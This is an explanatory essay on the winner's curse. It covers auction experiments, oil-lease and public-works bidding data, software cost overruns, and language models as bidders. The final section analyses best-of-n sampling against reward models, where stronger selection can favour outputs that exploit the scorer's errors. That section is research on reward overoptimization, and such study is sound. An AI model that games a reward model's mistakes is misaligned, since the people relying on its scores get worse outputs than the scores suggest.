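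The same problem arises in bidding for contracts, where the lowest price wins. Suppose a job costs $100 and four agents estimate the cost with errors of up to $20 either way. The lowest estimate averages $88. An agent that charges its estimate loses $12 on average if it wins, and one that adds a $10 margin still loses $2. The equilibrium price is the estimate plus $20, so the winner charges $108 on average and keeps $8.

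### Do bidders really lose money?

Cox and Isaac pointed out in 1984 that rational bidders would never suffer the winner's curse, in the sense of an expected loss, because they would allow for it in their bids. In the uniform example, a winner who bids ε below their signal never pays more than the prize is worth, even in a single auction, because no signal can exceed *v* by more than ε. Thaler therefore finds evidence of losses interesting, since the losses would have to come from mistakes or from something missing from the theory. Experimenters can look for such losses directly in the laboratory because they know the prize's true value.

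Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to MBA students at Boston University. Every jar was worth $8, though the students didn't know it. Thaler recounts that the students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overbidding. Yet over 48 auctions the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of about $2. The students got no feedback until the end, so the experiment shows how inexperienced people bid but not whether they would learn.

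People make a similar mistake when they have no rivals. In another experiment that Thaler describes, a company is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. The buyer makes one offer without knowing the value, and the owner accepts if the offer covers it. An offer of $60 loses money on average, though it looks sensible because the company's average value to the buyer is $75 across all cases. The owner accepts $60 only when the company is worth that much or less to them. Its value to the owner in those cases averages $30, so the buyer gets something worth $45 on average. Any accepted offer up to $100 loses a quarter of its amount on average. Most subjects offered between $50 and $75.

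In their 1986 experiment, Kagel and Levin gave experienced bidders uniform signals like those above. Groups of three or four earned about 65 percent of the equilibrium profit. Groups of six or seven lost money on average, though the equilibrium predicts a profit for them too, and some bidders went bankrupt. Bidders also bid higher when they faced more rivals. This is roughly what one would expect if experience had taught them to leave a profit margin but not to correct for the winner's estimate tending to be too high, since that strategy makes money in small groups and loses it in large ones.

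Critics objected that laboratory subjects can't lose more than their starting balance, so reckless bids might be rational. Lind and Plott (1991) ran auctions designed to remove this incentive, including some in which subjects competed to sell, and the winner's curse persisted. The objection may still apply to an AI agent whose operator doesn't make it bear its losses.

A two-bidder auction that Avery and Kagel ran in 1997 is a simple example of the mistake. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a theoretical paper on bidders who neglect what winning implies, uses it as a test case. Each bidder sees one number between 1 and 4, the prize is worth the sum of the two numbers, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. A naive bidder bids their own number plus 2.5, the average of the number they can't see. In equilibrium, each bidder bids twice their own number, because the two numbers would be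 equal in a tie. If both bidders are naive, the winner's profit is their own number minus 2.5, so they lose money whenever both numbers are below 2.5, which happens a quarter of the time. The winner's average profit is 0.5, half the equilibrium profit. Inexperienced bidders followed the naive pattern more often than experienced ones.

So Cox and Isaac are right about rational bidders, but people often have to lose money before they bid rationally, and they may have to learn again when the number of rivals changes.

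### Language models as bidders

Language models might be expected to do better than people because their training data includes textbook accounts of the winner's curse. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; revised September 2026) reports more than 1,000 auctions with five models. In the common-value auctions, the prize was worth between 20 and 29, and each bidder received a signal that could be up to 20 above or below the true value. The prompt explained this setup and told the model to maximize its expected profit. The model then wrote a plan of at most 100 words and a bid. Every bidder in an auction was a copy of the same model.

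For GPT-4o, the researchers also varied the number of bidders:

| Bidders | First-price: winner's mean profit | First-price: winners who profited | Second-price: winner's mean profit | Second-price: winners who profited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

The uniform-signal formula helps to explain the first-price losses. With four bidders, the highest signal is 12 above the true value on average, but the winner lost only 2.54, so the winning bid was about 9.5 below the highest signal. The same calculation gives 8.9, 8.8 and 9.5 for five, six and seven bidders. GPT-4o therefore shaded its bids by about the same amount however many rivals it had, and its losses grew because the highest signal was further above the true value in larger groups. Kagel and Levin's human bidders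 also raised their bids in larger groups, which added to their losses.

GPT-4o also seems to have made a cruder mistake, paying more than the prize could be worth. Values between 20 and 29 average 24.5, so if the seven-bidder auctions used this range, winners who lost 5.55 paid about 30 on average. A model could have avoided this by rereading the prompt, without thinking about what winning implies.

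With three bidders, all the models' first-price bids deviated substantially from the theoretical benchmark: 60 percent for GPT-4o, 54 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, nearly 60 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 54 percent for the small model Llama-3-8B. Shah and colleagues give a figure of 48 percent for humans. All five models, like people, deviated less under second-price rules.

GPT-5-mini is the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering. With private values, its bids were within 0.2 percent of the theoretical prediction in both first-price and second-price auctions. With common values, its deviations were 30 and 15 percent. This suggests that a model can bid well when values are private and still struggle when the prize has a common value. But the measure counts bids that are too low as well as too high, so it doesn't show that GPT-5-mini lost money. The standard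 equilibrium formula also doesn't apply well here, because with a range of 9 and errors of up to 20, every signal is too close to a limit. GPT-4o's losses are firmer evidence that models struggle with common values.

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports common-value auction experiments that used ChatGPT and DeepSeek in place of human bidders. Both models shaded their bids somewhat but still bid too aggressively when their estimates were high, and suffered the winner's curse. Showing them the outcomes of past auctions reduced the curse. Shah and colleagues found no such learning over 15 rounds with GPT-4o, but they tested this with private values, where the winner's curse does not arise.

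A better explanation of the rules may help too. When Shah and colleagues described a sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out of a rising auction, GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved slightly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse. These auctions also had private values. The new wording makes it easier to see why bidders should bid their value. In a common-value auction, that would be bad advice for a bidder that took its own estimate to be the value.

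The same concern applies to stronger models. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examined the plans models wrote before bidding in private-value auctions. A formal argument for truthful bidding was the main approach in 55 percent of GPT-5's plans and 43 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's, compared with at most 1.2 percent for any family of older or smaller models in the study's main panel. A model that can write out this proof can probably also derive the common-value equilibrium when given the textbook problem. It is less clear whether it would recognize that a real job has a common cost if nobody said so or supplied ε. The newest model these studies name in a common-value auction is GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, so they don't establish how the best current models would do.

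Models can also overbid for reasons unrelated to the winner's curse. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave six small reasoning models a private value and a menu of bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. When the models chose wrongly, they tended to pick the highest bid on the menu. With reasoning fixed at 768 tokens, the wrong choices cost 7 to 17 percent of the profit that a simple calculator earned. When allowed up to 4,096 tokens, the five models tested closed most or all of the gap between a model that did no reasoning and the calculator. Before attributing high bids to the winner's curse, an operator should check that the agent had enough tokens to finish its calculation.

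### When winning is better news

Winning is bad news in the uniform example because a bidder can win only by having the highest estimate. A bidder with a private advantage can win without the highest estimate. In a version of Avery and Kagel's auction, one bidder receives an extra 1 if it wins. Suppose both bidders are naive and one of them sees the number 2.5. If neither has the advantage, that bidder wins only when the rival's number is below 2.5, so the rival's number averages 1.75 when it wins. If that bidder has the advantage, it wins whenever the rival's number is below 3.5, and the average is 2.25. The rival's number averages 2.5 before anyone knows who won, so winning is still bad news for the advantaged bidder, but only slightly.

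The other bidder is worse off. With the same number, 2.5, it wins only if the advantaged rival's number is below 1.5. If both bidders are rational, even a small advantage can make the weaker one drop out, because the stronger bidder should continue at any price where the weaker one should stop. A company that already owns shares in a takeover target has a related advantage. In the model in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), it has to buy only the remaining shares if it wins, and it collects its part of the price if it loses.

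Winning can also be good news about the prize's value. In an example from Chen, Nguyen and Shum (2026), *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation*, a cosmetics brand wants to advertise to women and a beer brand wants to advertise to men. Both bid to show an ad to a user whose gender neither knows. If the cosmetics brand wins, the beer brand has probably seen signs that the user is a woman, which supports the cosmetics brand's own estimate.

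In their model the prize is worth 1 in one of two equally likely states and nothing in the other. Two bidders may want the same state or opposite ones, and each has a signal between 0 and 1. The chance of the first state is the average of the two signals. Suppose a bidder wants the first state and has a signal of 0.5. Before the auction, it expects the prize to be worth 0.5. If its rival wants the same state, winning means that the rival's signal was below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, and the expected value falls to 0.375. If the rival wants the opposite state, winning means that the rival's signal was above 0.5, or 0.75 on average, and the expected value rises to 0.625. The bidder doesn't know which kind of rival it faces. The two effects cancel if the chance that both want the same state, μ, is one-half. Winning raises the expected value if μ is lower and reduces it if μ is higher. For a signal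 *x* the change in expected value is (2μ − 1)(*x* − 1)/4, so the effect is largest for low signals.

The result depends on a two-bidder model that Chen and colleagues chose because they could solve it, and the equilibrium disappears if the bidders are certain to want opposite things. But the reasoning carries over to agents with different specialties. Suppose a program has a fault that could be in its database or its interface, and two agents, a database specialist and an interface specialist, inspect it before quoting a price for the repair. If the database specialist wins with a low price, the other agent's high price suggests that both agents think the fault is in the database. This gives the winner more reason to trust its estimate.

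When bidders don't know how many rivals they have, winning with a low bid can be weaker evidence that they overestimated the prize. Lauermann and Speit (2023) explain in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* that a low bid is more likely to win when few others have entered, so the winner may not have had the most optimistic estimate of a large group. In their model, there is no winner's curse at the very lowest or very highest bids, and the curse is strongest in the middle. Bidders with different low estimates may then submit the same bid. An AI agent asked for a quote without being told how many other agents were asked is in a similar position, and the fixed-*n* formula would make it too pessimistic about winning with a cautious quote.

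### Copies of one model and agents with different skills

Copies of one model with the same tools are close to the common-value case, so a copy that bids for a job should raise its cost estimate to allow for the number of copies. If one firm runs all the copies, it can do better by skipping the auction and averaging their estimates. With four independent errors of up to $20 either way, the average is unbiased and typically off by about $6, whereas the lowest estimate is $12 too low on average.

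But these experiments gave each copy an independent error, and copies estimating a real job are likely to make many of the same errors. Suppose that a job costs $100, that all four copies overlook the same $15 of work, and that their estimates otherwise vary by up to $5 either way. The estimates fall between $80 and $90, and the lowest averages $82. If each copy assumes its error is at most $5 and applies the equilibrium rule, the winner charges $87 on average and loses $13. Averaging the four estimates would still give a figure about $15 too low.

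When agents have different skills, each needs to correct only part of its cost estimate for the winner's curse. For example, the number of hidden faults in a program affects every agent's cost, but the time needed to fix each fault varies by agent, so only the estimate of the number of faults needs the correction. An agent should still adjust a surprisingly low estimate of its own fixing time toward its usual times, as it would if it were the only bidder.

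An agent can win an auction because it overrates its own skill. In *Agora* (2026), different models bid for parts of a task according to their confidence. With uncalibrated bids, the auction did 4 percent worse than a single model on MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with images. After calibration, it did 2 percent better than the single model.

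## What procurement and oil-lease auctions show

Oil companies and building contractors risk far more money than laboratory subjects do, and they bid year after year, so they have good reason to learn to avoid the winner's curse. To test whether they did, researchers need data on what a lease eventually proved to be worth or what a job actually cost.

### Did oil companies allow for the curse?

Offshore oil leases provide such data, because production records eventually reveal what each tract held. In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) studied 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that received bids between 1954 and 1970, roughly the period the Atlantic Richfield engineers complained about. Nobody had drilled in these areas, but companies could buy seismic surveys before a sale, and they often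 interpreted the same survey very differently. Hendricks and colleagues valued each tract's production through 1991 at sale-date prices, subtracted royalties and drilling costs, and discounted the result at 5 percent a year. They valued undrilled tracts at zero.

On average, the winner paid $6.2 million for a tract worth $10.5 million, in 1982 dollars, so the industry doesn't seem to have lost money. But these figures may overstate how well companies bid, because high oil prices after 1973 may have led them to pump more than they could have expected at the time of the sale. A tract's estimated value also depends on the discount rate. A dollar that arrives ten years after the sale is worth 61 cents at 5 percent but only 39 cents at 10 percent.

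To measure the curse, Hendricks and colleagues compared tracts on which a large company bid a given amount with tracts that a large company won at that price. A bid of $1 million tends to win when no rival valued the tract highly, so tracts won at $1 million were worth less than tracts that merely received a bid of that size. The gap was about $2 million with up to six large companies as potential bidders, and about $5 million with more. The table averages over bids of all sizes.

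| Potential large bidders | Tracts | Average winning bid | Average value | Measured curse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 501 | $2.76 million | $8.00 million | $2.73 million |
| 7 or more | 752 | $8.51 million | $12.12 million | $6.13 million |

This is the curse in the theorists' sense, which exists even when bidders fully allow for it. Average profits did not differ significantly between the more and less contested tracts. If the companies had ignored the curse, they should have earned much less on the more contested ones.

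A stricter test uses the reasoning about raising a bid by a dollar. From the pattern of rivals' bids, one can calculate what a company must have thought a tract was worth for its bid to have been the best choice. If companies ignored what winning implies about a tract's value, this figure should match the average value of all tracts that received such a bid. It did not match in either group. If companies correctly allowed for what winning implies, the figure should match the average value of tracts on which the company's bid tied with its strongest rival's. It did match on the more contested tracts, except among very low and very high bids. On the less contested tracts, companies that bid well over $1 million seem to have overestimated the tracts' value. They still made money on average, but less than they could have.

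Texaco did much worse than the other large companies. At every bid level, the tracts it bid on were worth less on average than its bids, even before accounting for which ones it won.

An earlier study by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) found that winners lost money on average when a tract drew seven or more bids. Kagel (2003) explains in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse: Lessons from the Economics Laboratory* that the companies may simply not have known how many rivals they had. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so a company that bid correctly for four rivals would overbid when eight turned up. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter avoid this problem by counting potential bidders, whose number a company could roughly estimate in advance. Its scouts could see who was surveying an area, though not which tracts a rival would bid on.

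### When more bidders raise the price

Buyers usually expect more competition to lower the price. In the earlier example of a job that costs $100, with estimates up to $20 off either way, the lowest estimate averages $90 with three bidders and about $86 with six. In equilibrium, every bidder adds $20 to their estimate, so the average price falls from $110 to about $106. But if each of the six bidders added over $4 more than each of the three did, the price would rise. Whether they do depends on the distribution of their errors and on how much of the cost is common to all bidders.

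Hong and Shum (2002), in *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, fitted a model with both common and private costs to bids for New Jersey construction contracts from 1989 to 1997. They found that the median cost to the state rose with the number of bidders in a large subset of the auctions. In a 2001 draft, they reported an increase of about 15 percent when the number of bidders went from three to six. Highway work was close to the pure common-value case, while differences between firms also mattered for bridge repairs.

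New Jersey did not vary the number of bidders at random, so Hong and Shum's result depends on their model. Hendricks and colleagues also point out that adding rivals may make bidders more cautious even when values are private, if those values are correlated. But if Hong and Shum are right, buyers can pay for the winner's curse even when no winner is disappointed, because careful contractors raise their bids to cover the risk.

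The economist Somaini found a similar pattern in Michigan's highway auctions by using distance instead of the number of bidders. Transport is expensive in this work, and the median winner was 17 miles from the job, compared with 26 for the median participant. Firms bid lower for jobs near their own plants, but four of the five largest did not bid lower for jobs near a competitor's plant, even though they faced a stronger rival there. This makes sense if they allow for the curse, because a firm that beats a rival with lower transport costs has reason to suspect that it underestimated the cost of the job.

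### Software projects and the lowest bid

Software firms seem to be less careful. Magne Jørgensen of Norway's Simula Research Laboratory interviewed managers who prepare bids and found that they commonly bid as usual or more aggressively when they face many competitors. In a simulation in Jørgensen and Grimstad (2005), *Over-Optimism in Software Development Projects*, each provider expected a 25 percent profit and the client took the lowest bid. With as few as five competent bidders, the winner lost substantial amounts in several realistic scenarios.

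As a rough calculation, suppose a project costs $100,000 and each provider bids 25 percent above its own estimate of the cost. A provider that wins with an estimate below $80,000 loses money. If five providers make unbiased estimates with normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate averages below $80,000 once the standard deviation of the errors exceeds about $17,000. Software estimates also tend to be too low on average, which makes losses more likely.

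Jørgensen's *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* describes a field study in which researchers invited 35 providers to make fixed-price bids for the same project and hired four of them. They chose one provider mainly on price, two on both price and competence, and one mainly on competence. The three chosen at least partly on price overran their cost estimates by 130 to 174 percent, while the one chosen mainly on competence overran by 15 percent. The cheapest provider delivered the worst software, and the client had to put more effort into supporting and monitoring providers with lower bids.

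Only four firms did the work, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The overruns also don't show that the cheap provider used more resources. The provider chosen for competence charged more than seven times as much as the one chosen on price. If their cost estimates differed by the same ratio, the cheap provider would have spent only about a third as much, even after an overrun of 174 percent. Some of the gap between the bids probably reflected a plan to build something simpler, so the client did not get the same product for less money.

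Low bids in this study also tended to come from firms that knew less about the job. Providers with relevant experience bid as much as 60 percent higher on average than those without it, and firms that joined while the requirements were still being written bid 70 percent higher than those that joined later. A buyer who picks the lowest bid may therefore favor firms that know less about the job, as well as firms that happened to estimate too low. Jørgensen recommends choosing two or three providers on competence alone and asking only those for a price.

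### How construction firms stay in business

Construction executives routinely bid for jobs whose cost they don't know. *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989) reports laboratory auctions in which executives with more than 20 years' experience on average competed to supply an item of unknown cost. Each received an estimate with a known maximum error, and the lowest bid won. In auctions with four bidders, the winning executives lost $1.01 on average, while equilibrium bidding would have earned them $5.42. A loss that small over 24 auctions could be chance, but the shortfall from equilibrium is large. Two-thirds of the winning bids were too low to break even on average, about the same share as among economics students.

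Unlike students in earlier experiments, the executives raised their bids slightly when the number of bidders went from four to seven, but not enough to keep their losses from growing. With estimates up to $12 off, their average loss rose from $0.57 to $1.98.

Firms that bid like this on real jobs would go bankrupt. One explanation for why contractors survive is that real costs differ between firms more than the laboratory costs did. After hearing the instructions, one participant asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" A firm with idle crews can afford to bid less than a busy one, so a low bid in the field is less likely to be a mistake. Dyer and Kagel (1996), in *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, add that experienced contractors have learned ways of evaluating jobs that keep them from bidding too low, and that the industry has mechanisms that let them escape when they do. Those methods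 are specific to a particular kind of work, which would explain why they didn't help in the laboratory.

Bidders can sometimes escape the winner's curse by withdrawing a mistaken bid, but the law limits when they can do so. *Mistakes in Bids*, a textbook chapter, explains that the mistake must be clerical, make a significant difference to the price, and be shown objectively by the bid documents. Adding a column of figures wrongly can qualify, but overestimating how fast a pile-driving crew will work cannot, because that is an error of judgment. Most of the errors behind the winner's curse are errors of judgment, so withdrawal mainly protects contractors from arithmetic mistakes.

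Even a claim of a clerical mistake can fail. *Can owners hold contractors to their erroneous bids* (2026), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes a contractor, Olympus, that asked for relief from a $708,000 mistake. The state agency decided that the bid contained no error and opposed the request. An appeals court emphasized the agency's wide discretion and sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the agency had abused it. Even with the mistake corrected, the bid would have been almost 15 percent below the next-lowest, a gap many owners would take as a warning.

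### How a low bid returns as a later cost

A contractor who can't withdraw may still recover money by renegotiating. Highway contracts offer many chances to do this because engineers can't predict exactly how much material the work will need. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007) examined 414 paving contracts that California's transportation department awarded in 1999 and 2000. Contractors bid a price for each item, such as a ton of asphalt, and the department multiplied these prices by its estimated quantities to find the lowest total. The final payment exceeded the winning bid by $155,092 on average, about 5 percent of the department's cost estimate.

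A contractor who spots errors in the estimated quantities can exploit them. Suppose the department expects to need 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk, but the contractor expects 30,000 and 7,000. If the contractor raises its asphalt price from $25 to $26.60 and cuts its sidewalk price from $9 to $5, its total bid stays the same, but it expects to collect $20,000 more. Bajari and colleagues found little of this in practice. When the quantity of an item exceeded the estimate by 10 percent, its price was only about 0.25 percent higher, perhaps because the department can reject bids with lopsided prices.

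Much of the 5 percent gap was payment for work that the original plans had left out, and experienced contractors could see some of this coming, so the gap does not measure the winner's curse. If changes were pure profit, contractors would lower their bids by a dollar for each dollar they expected to collect later. Instead, they bid higher on contracts with certain kinds of changes, which suggests that changes cost them more than they brought in. Changes leave crews idle and lead to disputes over money. In the version published in 2014, Bajari and colleagues put these disruption and bargaining costs at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid, much more than the contractors' profit markups. Contractors add the costs they expect to their bids, so a buyer with vague plans pays more.

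Low bids can cause more trouble where a winner can deliver late or badly without much penalty. Francesco Decarolis studied this in a 2014 paper on Italian public works, where some authorities had awarded contracts to the bid closest to an average of the bids and then switched to the lowest bid. Winning prices fell, but performance got worse. An average-bid rule avoids selecting the most optimistic contractor, but it also removes the reason to offer a good price. If a firm that could do the job for $80 expects every rival to bid $110, it does best to bid $110 too, and the award becomes something like a lottery.

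Screening low bids is a more selective remedy. European Union rules require public buyers to ask for an explanation when a tender looks abnormally low, and allow them to reject it if the explanation is unconvincing. Jørgensen similarly advises software clients to compare each bid with an independent estimate or the average bid, and to avoid bids far below that figure unless the provider can point to something like ready-made components or records of unusual productivity.

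Asking for an explanation matters because a low bid may be low for a good reason. If every bidder's estimate is equally reliable and the errors are normally distributed, the lowest bidder still has the lowest expected cost, and rejecting it automatically would waste money. Rejection makes more sense when occasional huge errors are likely or when a failing contractor would cause expensive damage.

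The buyer can also affect the estimates before anyone bids. In the executives' laboratory auctions, announcing the highest cost estimate raised the winning price by $2.91 on average, whereas equilibrium theory predicted a fall of $1.60. Overconfident bidders apparently learned from the announcement that the job might cost more than they thought. But Jørgensen reports that mentioning a low budget, or calling a task a "minor extension", made software estimates more optimistic. In a study of 30 firms, those that priced a full specification before a reduced one quoted 27 percent less on average for the reduced version than those that started with it. Repeatedly asking for a cheaper version may therefore produce a more optimistic estimate for the same work.

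### Honest error or deliberate understatement?

Cost overruns may also occur because people who want a project approved understate its cost on purpose. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg is the best-known advocate of this view. In 2002, he and two colleagues reported that 258 transport projects had cost 28 percent more than forecast on average, and that 86 percent of them had exceeded their forecasts. The researchers argued that honest forecasts would be too high about as often as too low, that forecasters would learn from their errors over the decades, and that lying better explained the pattern.

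*Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013) replies that completed projects can show such a bias even if the original forecasts were unbiased. This is bound to happen whenever forecasts influence which projects go ahead, because underestimating a project's cost improves its chances of approval. Forecasters then have no bias to correct, since their errors average zero across all the projects they assess, including the rejected ones.

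Selection alone could produce both of Flyvbjerg's figures. Suppose equally useful projects cost $100 million on average, and the true costs and forecasting errors each have a standard deviation of $21 million. The government approves the 28 percent of projects with the lowest forecasts. In the normal model, the approved projects have an average forecast of about $64 million and an average cost of about $82 million, an overrun of 28 percent. About 86 percent of them cost more than forecast. I chose these spreads to match Flyvbjerg's figures, so the match isn't evidence that the forecasters were honest, but it does show that overruns among completed projects can't settle whether they lied.

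Data on rejected projects would help much more. In this example, rejected projects would cost about 6 percent less than forecast if built, but if promoters routinely understate costs, many of them should have forecasts that are too low as well. Governments rarely build projects they have rejected, but independent engineers could re-estimate the costs, and sometimes a later government revives a project. Data on projects that were certain to go ahead whatever their forecast would help less, because there would be neither selection nor a motive to lie.

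Low forecasts across the whole pool still wouldn't prove dishonesty, since promoters may sincerely believe them. To show deliberate understatement, an investigator would need something like internal estimates higher than those submitted, or many forecasts revised to just below an approval limit. The explanations can also be true together, because a promoter who cuts 10 percent off every forecast still makes random errors, and the approval process will select the lowest forecasts.

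Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference-class forecasting, works to some extent whatever the cause. The planner finds similar completed projects, measures how far their costs exceeded their forecasts, and raises the new forecast accordingly. This can correct even an error that all forecasters share. But adding the same percentage to every forecast is cruder than shrinking each one toward the average. In the example, a forecast of $80 million should rise to $90 million and one of $50 million to $75 million. Adding 28 percent gives $102 million and $64 million, too much for the ordinary project and too little for the one that looks like a bargain. Dishonest promoters who know about the adjustment can also lower their forecasts further to offset it.

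### Which findings apply to AI proposals

The software results apply most directly to AI-generated proposals, because choosing by a low estimate has the same effect with or without an auction. In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen argues that selection can cause overruns wherever people choose between alternatives by cost or effort. A firm does this when it picks an AI-generated plan for its low projected cost. The independent estimate it checks the plan against should not come from the same model, because the two estimates would share errors.

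The oil companies' relative success may not carry over to AI agents. The companies lost their own money when they overbid, and a dozen large bidders competed repeatedly over many years. AI agents may have no money at stake, and their operators may replace the underlying models every few months. Dyer and colleagues expect the curse to be strongest in new markets and in those with high turnover, which describes AI agents well. The executives' losses in the laboratory also suggest that an agent with a good record on one kind of job may not estimate another kind correctly.

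Hong and Shum's finding that more competition can raise prices applies only if agents set prices and allow for the curse. A buyer that scores proposals with its own evaluator doesn't face higher bids when it asks for more proposals. But it may face a much larger pool than any oil company did. A detailed survey cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per area, which limited the number of serious bidders. A firm can generate hundreds of AI proposals for far less, so the most favorable error among them may be larger.

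Renegotiation costs will matter for AI work when the buyer's instructions are incomplete. An agent that follows the instructions may still have to redo the work once the buyer notices what they left out, and a low initial price is weak evidence of how much those changes will cost.

Unlike transport planners, AI buyers can also often carry out some of the proposals they rejected. A firm could build a random sample of rejected software designs in a test environment and compare their actual costs with the estimates. If the rejected designs cost less than estimated while the chosen ones cost more, selection is probably the main problem, and the firm should shrink the winner's estimate toward the average. If both cost more than estimated, the firm should raise all the estimates before comparing them with the cost of not doing the project.

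## Best-of-n selection with a reward model

In best-of-n sampling, a program sends one prompt to a language model n times, with enough randomness that the outputs differ, and returns the one a reward model scores highest. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever raises the score.

The winner may be worth less than its score suggests, and it may also be worth less than the winner of a smaller pool would have been. A buyer can deal with the first problem by discounting the score. The second is more serious because it means that adding outputs to the pool led to a worse choice.

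### Why more outputs can make the winner worse

If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every output, only the first problem occurs, because the winner's lead in score grows with n and a fixed share of that lead reflects better quality.

The selected output's average true value also keeps rising with other kinds of error as more outputs are drawn, provided that outputs with higher scores are better on average across the whole range of scores. Drawing more outputs tends to raise the winning score, so the winner gets worse on average only if higher scores go with lower average true value somewhere near the top of that range.

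Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the reward model scores 999 in 1,000 outputs perfectly. The remaining one is worthless but gets a score of 101, which beats every correctly scored output. The chance that n draws include at least one such output is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Draws | Chance of returning a worthless output | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
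| 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 91 | 90 |
| 31 | 3% | 97 | 94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 101 | 37 |

The true value peaks at 31 draws. With 1,000 draws, the winner's score is higher than with fewer draws, but the winner is worth less on average than a single output drawn at random. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the problem. If the buyer checked 100 random outputs, there would be a 90 percent chance that none of them was bad, in which case the scores would look perfect.

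Errors that don't favor bad outputs can still do harm if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous. If true values vary much less than the errors, the highest of many scores usually belongs to an ordinary output with a huge error, so the winner's true value drifts back toward the average as n grows. It falls below the average only if the largest errors favor bad outputs, as in the table. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that heavy-tailed errors are also a problem when developers train a model against a reward model, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

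### Right answers, wrong answers and extreme scores

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) describe best-of-n on tasks with right and wrong answers as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. With few draws, the result depends mainly on whether right or wrong answers have the higher average score, but with many draws it depends on which group produces more extreme high scores.

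A calculation with normally distributed scores shows how much this matters. Suppose one output in five is right, right answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have an average score of 0. The table gives the chance of returning a right answer when the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1 or 1.5, and when the buyer has an exact check instead of a reward model.

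| Draws | Exact check | Reward model, wrong answers' spread 1 | Reward model, wrong answers' spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 31% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 74% | 17% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 86% | 6% |

With an exact check, the buyer fails only if every output is wrong, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of draws. With the reward model and equal spreads, the chance of success approaches 100 percent, but much more slowly. With the wider spread for wrong answers, it peaks at about 31 percent after six or seven draws and then falls toward zero, even though right answers still score higher on average.

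Wrong answers could plausibly have the wider spread in practice, because some are obvious nonsense while others are long, fluent and wrong in only one step.

Yano and colleagues give a rough formula for the number of draws at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one:

*n*\* = exp[(difference in average scores)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)].

For the last column of the table, *n*\* is exp(1/0.5), or about 7. If the spread of wrong answers were 1.2 instead of 1.5, *n*\* would be about 270,000. The formula only approximates where the two maximums cross, and the chance of success can peak well before that. With a spread of 1.2, it peaks at about 47 percent between 100 and 200 draws and falls only to about 45 percent at 1,000, a decline a buyer would hardly notice. A small change in how the reward model scores bad outputs can determine whether extra draws do serious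 harm.

### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the decline well known in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgments, which were too expensive to collect for so many outputs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, selected outputs with the proxies, and measured the selected outputs' gold scores.

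They plotted the results against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the winners away from the model's ordinary outputs. For best-of-n it depends only on the number of draws:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The formula uses the natural logarithm. It holds because an output at percentile *u* of the scores is *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as common among winners as among ordinary outputs, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the winners. The divergence is 1.4 for ten draws, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand, and each tenfold increase in draws eventually adds about 2.3. The formula assumes that no two outputs tie. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, describe the formula as an upper bound that is exact under some assumptions.

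With *d* for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score as

*R*(*d*) = *d* × (α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The α term gives the gain from selecting better outputs, and the β term gives the loss from selecting the proxy's mistakes. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the peak comes at about 1,400 draws, and the whole gain would disappear only at about 200 billion. A decline this gradual is much milder than the one in the table of worthless outputs. The fitted curve describes an average over many prompts and is not a law that every reward model has to follow.

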